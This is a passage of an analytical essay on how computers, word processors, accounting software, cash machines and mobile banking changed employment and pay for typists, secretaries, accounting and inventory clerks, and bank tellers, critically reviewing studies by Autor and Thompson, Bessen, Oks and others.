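Hunt and Hunt calculated that, under these projections, clerical employment would fall by 1.4% between 1982 and 1995, from 18.0 million to 17.8 million, while total employment grew by 34%. The number of secretaries would fall by 7.2%, from 4.95 million to 4.59 million. This category evidently included typists and stenographers, because the three occupations together had 4.95 million workers in the 1980 census.

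In Leontief and Duchin's main automation scenario, the economy would need more workers in 2000 than were likely to be available. They were more worried about a mismatch of skills than about mass unemployment, which they did not predict. If training didn't change, more than five million clerical workers could be out of work in 1990 while a similar number of other jobs stayed vacant.

Hunt and Hunt thought the assumed time savings of 80% were impossible to believe. The figure came from a trade magazine article, the most optimistic source that Leontief and Duchin cited. Other studies they mentioned had found savings of 20% or up to 50%. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work, but Hunt and Hunt expected offices to use them for more drafts, more form letters and more frequent reports.

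The sceptics were closer to the truth about clerical work as a whole. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's summary, Leontief and Duchin's main scenario had the clerical share of employment falling from 17.8% in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000. Office and administrative support workers were 11.4% of employees in 2025, but the scenario's clerical category also included cashiers, and adding them raises the 2025 share to about 13.4%. The clerical share was therefore still above the level projected for 2000 a quarter of a century later.

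Employment of typists and secretaries, however, eventually fell by much more than 7%. In 2025 the two occupations had 3.3 million workers, a third fewer than in 1982. Hunt and Hunt were probably right that computers would lead to more drafts, but the people writing them could do their own typing. Both sides concentrated on how much faster typists would work with word processors, but the bigger threat to typists' jobs was that their managers would get word processors too.

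The Office of Technology Assessment paid more attention to this possibility. In a 1985 report, it judged that office jobs would most likely grow more slowly and eventually perhaps fall in number, though it stressed that this was uncertain. It criticised the Bureau of Labor Statistics for giving too little weight to technological change in projecting that office employment would grow by about 25% over a decade. It also discussed a Georgia Institute of Technology study's prediction that clerical employment would fall by 22% in insurance and 10% in banking between 1980 and 2000.

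The agency's cautious forecast has proved fairly accurate. Office support jobs rose from less than 12% of American employment in 1950 to a peak of about 17% by 1980, then fell back to their 1950s share by 2019, according to NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). But excluding cashiers, the total number of these jobs was similar in 1980 (about 17.5 million clerical workers) and 2025 (17.8 million office support workers), although the definitions differ somewhat.

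Official forecasters still underestimated the decline of typing in 2004. That year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* cited scanning and voice recognition among the reasons for the expected decline. The Bureau projected a loss of 93,000 typist jobs over the decade. In its household survey, the number of full-time typists alone fell by 167,000, from 257,000 to 90,000.

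The British clerical workers' union APEX was concerned about word processors before personal computers were common. Cooper, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, summarises a 1980 article by A. Wight, written from the union's point of view. Wight complained that employers reduced the issue to "one terminal in, one girl out". He thought they were giving up a chance to make office jobs more interesting in return for savings of typically only 2 to 4% of office labour costs.

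Wight also worried that the timing could make even a small loss of office jobs serious. Total British employment had grown by only 100,000 between 1968 and 1978, and forecasters expected another two million people to join the labour force by 1991. APEX wanted employers to negotiate "New Technology Agreements" with unions before installing the equipment. The employers' slogan turned out to be roughly right about American typing pools but misleading about secretaries.

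### What software did to hiring and pay

Employment totals can't show how the remaining office jobs changed. Dillender and Forsythe (2022) studied this in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, using online advertisements for office and administrative support jobs from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. This group includes secretaries as well as clerks who use accounting software.

When a firm started asking for new software in a particular job, it also asked for more skills. It added tasks from higher-skilled office work without removing existing duties, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Employers ask more of office and administrative support workers*. A secretary's job might therefore survive but become harder to get for someone with only basic office skills. However, job advertisements describe the applicant an employer wants, and the person hired may not have every skill listed.

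Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labour markets. A thriving area might buy more software and also hire more people for reasons unrelated to the software, so they used national patterns of software adoption to isolate the part of local adoption that did not depend on local conditions. A one-standard-deviation increase in software use, a fairly typical difference between areas, reduced the share of people working in office support by about one percentage point and raised the pay of college graduates in those jobs by more than 3%.

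Total local employment increased, but the gains went mainly to college-educated women. Outside office support, wages fell for workers both with and without degrees. An earlier version of the study, from 2019, found that average wages rose across the local population, so any wage benefit is less certain than the change in skills. The study also starts long after most typing pools had closed, so it is better evidence about modern secretaries than about the typists of the 1970s and 1980s.

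### Who lost, and what women's employment can show

Most of the people who lost typing jobs were women. In 2000, women held 268,000 of the 282,000 full-time typing jobs, or 95%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The losses also differed by race. Hunt and Hunt found that Black women in clerical work in 1980 were less likely than other women to be secretaries and more likely to be file clerks or data entry keyers, jobs that later shrank much faster.

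Women without a degree probably lost more than graduates. Clerical work had long been a way into employment for young people, disadvantaged workers and women returning to work. A high school diploma is still the usual requirement for secretaries, but Dillender and Forsythe's results suggest that new software made employers more selective. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that automation was removing some of the jobs that had led clerks into management, just as more women and minority workers were gaining access to them.

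There is less evidence about age. The long decline must have kept out many young women who would once have become typists. General secretaries were 47.3 years old on average in 2023, according to Data USA's *Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical, and executive*. That would fit an occupation that older workers stay in and fewer young people join, but an average age doesn't show how many older typists lost their jobs or what they did next.

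Cochrane is more optimistic. Over the postwar decades, the female labour force grew from 20 million to 75 million, and women's pay rose relative to men's. He points out that someone in 1970 who knew that office automation was coming, and that millions more women wanted jobs, might have predicted mass unemployment among women. He concludes that "the typing pool got better jobs", although he accepts that some people with specialised skills such as shorthand did less well.

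These figures are strong evidence that the economy had no fixed number of jobs for women, but much weaker evidence about what happened to the typists. About 42 million American women were working in 1979, and there were about 800,000 typists in 1980. Even if every typist had lost her job and never worked again, women's employment would have fallen by only about 2%, and growth of tens of millions would have hidden that loss.

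The better jobs could also have gone to women other than the former typists. A 50-year-old typist might have retired early while a 22-year-old graduate became an accountant, and the totals would still have improved. Something similar had happened among telephone operators after the dial arrived. Cochrane's figures cover women as a group, and Dillender and Forsythe compare jobs and local areas, so neither can show whether former typists got better jobs.

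Typists who lost their jobs in the 1970s had an obvious alternative in secretarial work. The country added almost five secretarial jobs for every typing job that disappeared during that decade, and many of them used the same skills. By the 2000s that alternative was much weaker, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics was projecting job losses for both typists and general secretaries.

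## Accounting clerks and inventory clerks under the same software

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine record-keeping, and computers took over a large part of it. Yet the two occupations moved in opposite directions. The US estimates below come from Autor and Thompson (2025), *Expertise*. Hourly pay is adjusted for inflation, and accounting clerks include bookkeepers.

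| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their average hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their average hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980, inventory clerks were the better paid of the two. By 2018, accounting clerks earned 46% more than they did.

The number of accounting clerks fell by only about 1% a year, so most employers could avoid layoffs and still hire new clerks every year.

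### What the software took over

A clerk who kept a business's accounts in a paper ledger wrote down each transaction, copied the amount into the right account, added up the columns and looked for the mistake if the totals did not agree. A spreadsheet recalculates the totals when someone changes a figure. An accounting package also copies each entry into the accounts it affects and produces the reports.

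Autor and Thompson write that this software removed filing and basic arithmetic from the job but left the complicated reconciliations and problem-solving. Clerks still enter transactions, check them and track down discrepancies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. The Bureau expects them to do less data entry and more analysis, such as pointing out where a client could save money.

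Inventory clerks kept records of stock, checked goods against specifications and worked out prices. Handheld scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and price calculations, which had required significant training. The remaining work was mostly counting, weighing and shelving goods.

### Why it matters which tasks go

Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, explain the contrast by the kind of task that computers removed from each job. They define expertise as the ability to do a specific task that most people cannot do without training. Their example compares crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but almost any adult could do the first and very few could do the second. Median pay was $36,370 a year for crossing guards and $137,380 for air traffic controllers.

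The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can do any task at or below their level of expertise but none above it, so a skilled bookkeeper can count boxes, but someone who counts boxes may not be able to keep books. The second is that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks in it that machines don't.

Suppose a job has four tasks that need expertise of 1, 2, 3 and 6, an average of 3. If software takes over the two easiest tasks, the average rises to 4.5. People who can do the two remaining tasks get more of them done because they no longer spend time on the easy ones. Autor and Thompson expect pay to rise and employment to fall relative to other occupations, as happened to accounting clerks.

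If software takes over the hardest task instead, the average falls to 2, and anyone with expertise of 3 can do the job. More people can apply, so employment rises and pay falls, as happened to inventory clerks. The same task can be hard for one occupation and easy for another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a central skill for an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads could help professors and hurt editorial assistants.

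An approach that only counts tasks would treat the two cases alike, because both jobs lose tasks. Autor and Thompson think the number of tasks matters because it affects how much work there is to do, and that expertise also matters because it affects how many people can do it.

| Change in the job | Expected effect on pay | Expected effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Loses easy tasks, so average expertise rises | Up | Down |
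| Loses hard tasks, so average expertise falls | Down | Up |
| Has more tasks in total | Up | Up |
| Has fewer tasks in total | Down | Down |

The explanation for accounting clerks has a gap. In Autor and Thompson's formal model, a job's hardest remaining task sets the barrier to entry, so removing easier tasks leaves the barrier unchanged. Employment in a job that loses only easy tasks therefore stays constant in the model, and falls only relative to jobs that have just lost their hardest tasks. In their data analysis, Autor and Thompson use the average expertise of a job's tasks instead of the maximum.

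A more ordinary reason the bar might rise is that clerks don't all do the same tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, entry-level accounting clerks may record transactions and add up accounts, while more advanced ones check that the data are complete and code documents. Software that does the recording and adding could eliminate the junior job, which gives people who can't yet do the senior one a way into the occupation.

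### Measuring expertise from vocabulary

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They took each occupation's tasks from two official sources, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 version of O*NET, the online database that replaced it. Because the two sources describe the same task in different words, the researchers used a language model to match tasks by meaning. The 2018 task list for file clerks no longer included operating a keypunch machine, but it now included entering data into a computer system.

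They then estimated how much expertise each task required from the words in its description. Specialists use technical terms because a single word saves a long explanation. Economists say "elasticity" to each other, for example, but use plainer language with people who may not know the term. A word therefore suggests expertise if it is rare and it is easy to guess which subject it comes from. "Pernicious" is rare but doesn't suggest expertise, because it appears in writing about almost any subject.

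Autor and Thompson measured expertise with an index of word frequency based on 60,000 samples of school and college reading. A word scores lower if it is rare or confined to a few subjects, and a difference of ten points corresponds to a tenfold difference in frequency. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. They subtracted the scores from 100, so that a higher number means more expertise, and averaged them across the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. They also adjusted the scores of words such as "mop", which is rare in print but familiar to children.

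The method produces some odd scores. Physicists' task of devising "procedures for physical testing of materials" gets a low expertise score because the words are common, and dental assistants score higher than computer scientists. Comparing an occupation with itself over time should remove some of these errors, but not those that affect only the tasks the occupation gained or lost.

Even so, the scores predict pay. Occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018. Those gaps shrink to about 7% and 12% after allowing for workers' education and the broad type of job.

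The more important test concerns changes over time. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. A rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall in employment of about 5%. A 10% increase in the number of tasks went with about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment. All four results were in the direction Autor and Thompson expected.

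But a full standard deviation is a very large change. Clerical occupations as a group gained only about 0.12 standard deviations over the four decades, which on this estimate would raise pay by 2%. Changes in expertise on their own account for less than 4% of the variation between occupations in pay growth and about 2% in employment growth. Expertise seems to have had an effect, but most of the change in a typical occupation's pay and employment had other causes.

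These are also correlations, and something else could have changed both an occupation's tasks and its pay. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if computers had removed every routine task on its 1977 list. Routine tasks made up 66% of the tasks that later disappeared and 17% of the new ones. Relative pay fell in occupations that would have lost expertise under this calculation and rose in those that would have gained it.

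The equivalent result for employment was close to zero until the researchers dropped four occupations with extreme job losses, including telephone operators. They also excluded typists and bank tellers from this test because every task listed for those jobs was routine, which left no remaining work to score. The expertise account is therefore most useful for jobs that a machine automates only in part.

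### Accountants and analysts after the spreadsheet

According to GlobeSt, Burn-Murdoch argues that once spreadsheets caught on in the 1980s, employers needed fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks, but accountants and analysts gained new opportunities. Those opportunities likely arose because managers who could see a budget recalculated in minutes asked for more versions of it, and someone had to choose the assumptions and interpret the results.

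The timing for clerks is less clear. The 1990 census found 1.92 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the labour force, according to a U.S. Census Bureau conversion table. That figure includes unemployed clerks, so it is not strictly comparable with Autor and Thompson's 1.62 million for 1980, but it does not suggest a collapse in the spreadsheet's first decade. Much of the decline probably came later. The number of full-time clerks fell from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 1,004,000 in 2004, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

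Employment in accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services rose by 15% between 2017 and 2025, according to *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. This figure includes everyone who works at those firms, not only accountants, and omits accountants employed elsewhere. The data also begin more than thirty years after the spreadsheet arrived, so they can't be used to confirm how many accounting or analyst jobs spreadsheets created.

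In May 2025, median pay was $83,680 for accountants and auditors and $91,640 for budget analysts, compared with $50,670 for accounting clerks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that some clerks become accountants, but they need more education. Accountants typically have a bachelor's degree, while clerks usually need some college but no degree.

### Did inventory work really grow so much?

The 175% rise in inventory clerks is probably far too high, because the definition of the job changed. The 1990 census counted stock and inventory clerks separately from "stock handlers and baggers". The 2000 census introduced a new category, "stock clerks and order fillers". The U.S. Census Bureau calculated that this category would have included 621,000 of the 712,000 inventory clerks counted in 1990, along with 574,000 stock handlers and baggers and some smaller groups, for a total of about 1.3 million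 people.

Autor and Thompson use occupation codes intended to be consistent over time, but it is hard to separate inventory clerks from baggers once the census counts them together. Their count rises from 538,000 in 1980 to 1.48 million in 2018, but the first figure appears to cover the old, narrow occupation and the second the new, broad one. If so, the change of definition multiplied the total by about 1.85, and the remaining growth is about 48%, no faster than the growth of American employment as a whole. If stock handlers and baggers earned less than inventory clerks, adding them would also have lowered average pay without any change in the work.

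Redefinition matters much less for accounting clerks. The same revision moved about 7% of them into other categories, so it cannot explain most of the 32% fall. But estimates of their number still vary widely by source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.53 million jobs for these clerks in 2025, while Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* gives 1.17 million people in 2024. Comparing the Bureau's figure with Autor and Thompson's for 1980 would suggest that the occupation had barely shrunk.

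The growth of warehousing that came with online shopping may also have contributed to the rise in inventory work. Autor and Thompson use the example of Amazon, whose inventory systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs while the company became the country's second-largest private employer. Higher demand alone should have raised pay as well as employment, so the fall in pay is some evidence that the job had become easier to enter, though the change of definition weakens it.

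Amazon plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots over the coming decades. Autor and Thompson think the remaining jobs could then become scarcer, more technical and better paid, which would reverse the earlier trend.

### Did accounting clerks really gain?

The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above 1, but they acknowledge that saturated demand is a plausible alternative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a similar explanation, projecting a further 6% fall by 2035 because software lets fewer employees do the same amount of work.

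A shortage of qualified people seems less likely. The share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 20% in 1980 to about 36% in 2018, so employers should have had more candidates for advanced bookkeeping.

The rise in pay is the best argument against the saturated-demand explanation, since weaker demand alone should have pushed pay down. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose half of 100 clerks earn $10 an hour and half earn $16, an average of $13. If 32 of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises 11%, to $14.41. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from genuine raises across the occupations they studied. Their results suggest that both contributed, but are too imprecise to show how much each did.

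The 39% rise is also less unusual than it looks. In Autor and Thompson's data, average pay rose by roughly a quarter for all workers between 1980 and 2018 and by roughly 40% for women. Women made up 86.5% of bookkeeping clerks in 2024, according to Data USA. Some of the rise in women's pay came from women moving into better-paid occupations, so a 39% rise within one occupation is still a good result, but it isn't clear that software caused much of it.

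Clerks who lost their jobs did not benefit from the higher average, which covers only the people who stayed or joined later. If the decline happened mostly by attrition, the people who lost most were those without much training who would once have started as junior clerks. Inventory clerks could keep their jobs and still lose, because their training became less valuable. An accounting clerk who had to leave usually needed a degree to become an accountant. Inventory work was easier to enter, but by 2018 it paid about a third less than the job she had lost.

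## Bank tellers, the cash machine and the mobile phone

A bank teller cashes cheques, takes deposits and answers customers' questions at a branch counter. The job usually requires a high school diploma and brief training. The United States had slightly more tellers in 2002 than in 1985, even though banks had installed machines that could pay out cash and accept deposits. Economists have often used this history to argue that automation need not reduce employment. But the number of tellers fell by more than a third between 2014 and 2025, as customers did more of their banking on computers and phones.

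### Cash machines spread and tellers stay

Chemical Bank installed the first cash machine in the United States at a Long Island branch in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Customers were slow to adopt the machines. The blogger David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, writes that Citibank spent $50 million on them in 1977, and most customers at one branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller. But a machine transaction cost the bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller. Machines also worked at night, and because the law did not treat them as branches, a bank could install them in states where it could not open a branch.

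The United States had 13,800 cash machines in 1979, according to the National Academies' *Retail Banking*. It had 60,000 in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002, according to the economics blog Econlife (2015). Ben Craig, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) that cash machine transactions rose from fewer than 10 million in 1975 to 3.5 billion in 1985 and 10 billion in 1995.

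Some of those transactions were extra business that tellers had never handled. Customers began to withdraw money more often and wanted machines in more places, according to the Boston Fed's *Banking in the Age of Information Technology*. At the costs Oks gives, the bank saved nothing when a customer replaced one teller visit with four machine visits.

Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines grew almost sixfold while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife. *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. If the two sources count tellers in the same way, about two-thirds of the increase from 1970 to 2010 came before 1985, when cash machines were still fairly scarce. The occupation kept growing after the machines became common, but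 much more slowly.

### Why tellers kept their jobs

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons why tellers survived. The first is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers could therefore afford to open more branches, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

The second reason is that tellers' remaining work became more valuable. Unlike a cash machine, a teller could get to know the owner of a small business and interest her in a loan, so banks wanted tellers who could sell. American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage*, a trade report from the mid-1990s, describes a sales training programme for every teller at KeyCorp. Some banks had dropped the word "teller", including Bank of Boston, which called its tellers service associates.

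### Problems with the branch figures

Bessen's numbers imply a 7% fall in urban teller jobs. If the number of tellers per urban branch falls from 20 to 13 and the number of branches rises by 43%, the number of urban tellers changes by a factor of 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93.

The underlying data fit the story even less well. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) gives the same figures, but its fall from 20 to 13 refers to all employees at a branch, including managers and loan officers. Hannan and Hanweck also estimated it only roughly, from counts of bank offices in broad size bands, and left out offices with 100 or more staff.

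The 43% increase in urban branches covers only commercial banks, between 1988 and 2006. Savings associations, which also take deposits, lost many branches over those years, and commercial banks took over some of them. When a commercial bank buys a savings association's branch, the number of commercial bank branches rises even though no new branch has opened. If both kinds of institution are counted, the number of urban branches increased by only 13%.

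Including savings associations makes the employment figures worse, because they lost branches and had slightly fewer staff in each. Rural commercial bank branches also went from 22 employees each to 14 while their number rose by 27%, which implies about 19% fewer staff. Total branch employment therefore almost certainly fell after 1988.

The national number of tellers could still have held steady, because tellers may have become a larger share of branch staff. Craig describes software taking over bookkeeping and loan assessment, so other branch jobs may have shrunk faster than teller jobs. If half of branch staff were tellers in 1988, a rise to 54% would have been enough to offset a 7% fall in staff. The national total also includes tellers at credit unions, which Hannan and Hanweck leave out.

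Part-time work may also have kept the number of tellers up while their total hours fell. American Banker reported that banks were shifting tellers to part-time jobs. But this can't explain the growth in teller jobs after 2000. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2015) finds that full-time-equivalent teller jobs grew 2.0% a year from 2000, faster than the labour force as a whole.

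Bank employment peaked at about 1.5 million in 1989 and had fallen by more than 6% by 1996, while the rest of the economy was adding jobs. Craig blamed technology and found that acquisitions reduced employment by only 1 to 2% at the banks involved. His longer study, *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), found that technology explained the decline only at large banks. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, gave more weight to bank failures and mergers, and wrote only that cash machines "may have contributed". These figures cover all bank staff, so the number of tellers could have held steady. But they show that Bessen's account covers a longer period in which bank employment rose, fell and recovered.

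### Why banks opened more branches

Changes in the law also encouraged banks to open branches. In 1975, only 14 states let a bank open branches anywhere in the state, according to *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan). By 1990 all but three did, and from 1997 a federal law let banks open branches across the country. *Banks in Space* (Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, 2024) found that large banks used this freedom mostly to add branches in new places, while many small banks disappeared.

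Hannan and Hanweck tried to measure the effect by comparing more than 2,000 local markets between 1988 and 2004. After adjusting for population, income and other differences, they found that full statewide branching was associated with about 10% more branches in urban markets and 5% more in rural ones. The urban estimate is close to the entire 13% rise in urban branches, but it applies only where the law changed during the study period. Many states had changed their laws earlier, so deregulation probably explains less of the growth after 1988 than those two figures suggest, and more of the growth before 1988.

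Population and income mattered at least as much. In urban markets, a 10% larger population was associated with 7% more branches, and 10% higher income per person with 6% more. The American population grew by 21% between 1988 and 2005. On Hannan and Hanweck's estimate, population growth alone would have increased the number of branches by about 14%, and rising incomes should have added more. Together, they could explain the growth in branches even if cash machines had no effect.

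Longer-run figures also make it doubtful that cash machines started the expansion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking* reports that the number of bank offices grew nearly twice as fast as the population between 1970 and 2014. But it also reports that there were more offices per person in 2014 than at any time before 1977, which implies that the country had already reached roughly the 2014 level by 1977, before the 1979 count of 13,800 machines.

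Bessen's explanation may still be partly right. Without cash machines, each new branch would have needed more staff, and banks might have opened fewer of them. Hannan and Hanweck found that the markets where branches multiplied fastest also had the largest falls in staff per branch. They do not claim that one caused the other, but the pattern fits Bessen's explanation. The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that a growing, richer population and looser laws created demand for branches, and that this demand offset much of the labour that cash machines saved.

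### The decline since 2010

Counts of tellers after 2010 differ mainly because some leave out part-time jobs. Oks counts only full-time tellers and gives 332,000 for 2010 and 164,000 for 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* includes part-time jobs and gives 339,200 for 2025. The table adds the Ford School's approximate total for 2010 and earlier Bureau figures from PaymentsJournal's *Why Bank Tellers Won’t Become Extinct Any Time Soon* and the personal finance site Bankrate.

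| Year | All teller jobs | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 600,000 | 332,000 |
| 2014 | 520,000 | – |
| 2016 | 502,700 | 235,000 |
| 2022 | – | 164,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | – |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | – |

Both columns show a similar fall after 2016. Full-time tellers fell by 30% in six years, and all teller jobs by 33% in nine. Part-time work can't fully explain why the two columns differ in size, because the Bureau describes most tellers as full-time, yet Oks's count of full-time tellers for 2016 is less than half of the Bureau's count of all teller jobs.

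Oks does not name the source of his data, which may be a household survey in which people describe their own jobs. Bankrate reports that banks were turning tellers into "universal bankers", who work at the counter and at a desk where customers discuss loans and accounts. Some might no longer describe themselves as tellers. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than the number of tellers in any one year.

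Teller jobs disappeared much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected. In 2014 it projected that the number would fall from 520,000 to 480,000 by 2024. Bankrate was already reporting 481,490 tellers in March 2019, and by 2025 the number was about 140,000 below the 2024 projection. The Bureau now expects it to fall another 13% by 2035, or about 1.4% a year. It fell by an average of 3.8% a year between 2014 and 2025, and another decade at that rate would leave about 230,000 jobs.

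### Why Oks blames the phone

Oks accepts that cash machines did not reduce the number of tellers. He argues that this was because the machines replaced tasks inside a branch that customers still visited. A teller who spent less time counting cash could spend more time selling. Mobile banking was different because it let customers check balances, move money and deposit cheques without going to the branch. If few people come in, a teller has less cash to handle and fewer people to sell to. The second half of Bessen's explanation therefore depended on customers continuing to visit.

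The timing seems to fit, since Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007 and Oks says the number of tellers began to fall shortly after 2010, long after cash machines had become common. He points to Bank of America, which closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025. The bank's total staff fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. Its chief executive called the iPhone a "game changer" that let customers carry a branch in their pockets.

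Oks argues from this case that technologies displace workers much more often by creating new ways of doing things that don't need them than by automating tasks within the old ones. He applies the same argument to AI.

### Did phones close the branches?

*How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, reports that the United States had more than 90,000 bank branches at the peak in 2010 and had lost roughly 20,000 by 2023. Closures have exceeded openings every year since 2010.

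The three economists sorted branches into ten groups by how readily local customers moved their money for better interest rates. In the most recent period, banks closed about 5% of branches a year in the most rate-sensitive group and less than 2% where customers were less sensitive. Rate-sensitive customers tend to be younger and better educated, and they take up mobile banking sooner.

But these branches may close for reasons other than a lack of visitors. Banks profit from deposits by paying less interest than they could earn on the money elsewhere, so they make less from customers who shop around for better rates. In their paper, *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025), Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the profitability of deposits is the main driver of branch openings and closures. In their slides, *The Decline of Branch Banking* (2025), they estimate that a one-standard-deviation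 fall in this profitability explains a quarter of the decline in branches during the pandemic. Technology contributes both by making branches less useful and by making it easier to move money.

The locations of the remaining branches are also consistent with Oks's account. FDIC (2024) reports that metropolitan areas have lost 0.7 offices per 10,000 people since 1987, more than smaller towns or rural areas, and now have 2.6, compared with 4.8 in rural areas. In the agency's 2015 household survey (summarised in *Share of U.S. Households without a Bank Account Drops*), older, poorer, less educated and rural households were especially likely to use tellers.

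However, branch closures account for less than half of the fall in tellers, and the rest came from having fewer tellers in each branch. If the number of full-time tellers had fallen only in line with branches, by about 22%, there would still have been almost 260,000 in 2022, but Oks counts 164,000.

The number of bank offices fell slowly at first, by only 4.8% between 2009 and 2014, from 99,500 to 94,725, as Goolik (2015) reports from an FDIC study. By June 2016, the FDIC counted 91,851 offices, about 8% fewer than in 2009. The number of full-time tellers fell faster, by 29% between 2010 and 2016 by Oks's count. The phone's early effect was therefore more like the cash machine's than Oks suggests, since both let banks run a branch with fewer tellers. The biggest change after 2010 was that banks no longer opened enough new branches to make up for having fewer tellers in each one.

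### Other causes of the decline

Customers were using tellers less often well before they had smartphones. According to Finextra's *Branches hold strong in face of digital onslaught*, the average office handled 11,700 teller transactions a month in 1992 and 6,400 in 2013, a fall of 45%. Part of that fall may have come from banks spreading the same business over more offices. But smartphones existed for only the last few years of the period, so they cannot explain most of the fall.

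A reader commenting on Oks's essay asked why the iPhone had mattered more than the personal computer, since online banking was already fairly common by 2005. The FDIC reported that visiting a teller was still the most common way for households to use their accounts in 2013. By 2015, 36.9% of households mainly used online banking and 28.2% mainly used tellers. The agency mentions mobile banking separately, so many of the online customers were probably using a computer. The phone seems to have sped up a move away from tellers that had begun with cash machines and home computers.

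The law also had to change before people could deposit cheques by phone instead of visiting a branch. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* says the Check 21 Act, a 2003 federal law, helped make this possible.

The financial crisis and bank mergers probably contributed to branch closures too. *The demise of branch banking* (2023), a study of 3,143 counties over 26 years, found that changes in the number of branches were related to technology, but also strongly related to weak banks and consolidation. Oks dismisses the crisis as a cause because the country had about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007. That rules out a sudden loss of teller jobs during the crisis, but weakened banks could still have closed branches later.

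Low interest rates gave banks another reason to cut back on branches. Hannan and Hanweck found that when banks earned 10% more on their loans and investments, there were about 3% more urban branches. Rates fell close to zero after 2008 and stayed low for years, which would have made deposits, and the branches that collected them, less valuable even without smartphones.

The pandemic then accelerated the decline. Banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020, and mobile phone location data show that visits fell steeply between 2019 and 2021. But the pandemic can't have started the decline, since Oks's count had already fallen 29% by 2016.

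Newer cash machines may also replace more of the remaining tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects each branch to need fewer tellers as machines take over issuing debit cards and as video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches. Cash machines did not cut teller employment in the 1990s, but more capable ones could do so now.

### Who lost, and where the work went

Wolf and Lockard estimate that about 11% of office workers normally leave their occupation each year. Even the faster decline in Oks's figures, almost 6% a year, is slower than that. Banks could therefore have made most of the cuts by not replacing tellers who left, in which case the loss would have fallen mainly on people who would otherwise have become tellers. The Bureau still projects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who leave.

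In Craig's figures from the 1990s, about 78% of people who had worked mainly in banking the previous year still did. Another 13.5% worked in other industries, 6% had left the labour force and 2% were unemployed. More than half of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 26 weeks. These figures include managers and programmers as well as tellers, and they don't show what people earned in their next jobs.

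Customers now do much of the tellers' work themselves, such as photographing cheques and making transfers. Oks says banks needed software developers to build the apps and customer service representatives to deal with problems. He describes this as replacing a middle-skill job with a few high-skill jobs and many low-skill ones.

Pay figures support only part of that description. In May 2025, customer service representatives earned a median of $44,770, slightly more than the $43,030 tellers earned. Some tellers become loan officers, whose median pay was $76,690, but that job typically requires a bachelor's degree.

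### Tellers as a reassuring example

In June 2011, President Obama used cash machines as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. Tellers were a poor example at the time, because their numbers had not fallen as the machines spread. But the number of tellers was falling by the time economists had popularized the argument that cash machines had not reduced teller jobs.

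Bessen published *Toil and Technology* in March 2015. That November he suggested that the cash machine might be a representative example of automation, and in September 2016 he again wrote that the teller case "may be typical rather than exceptional". His figure of 2.0% annual growth is an average starting in 2000, and an average over such a long period can stay positive for several years after a decline begins. But he also warned in 2016 that demand eventually becomes less responsive to lower prices, and that computers might cause job losses in the future.

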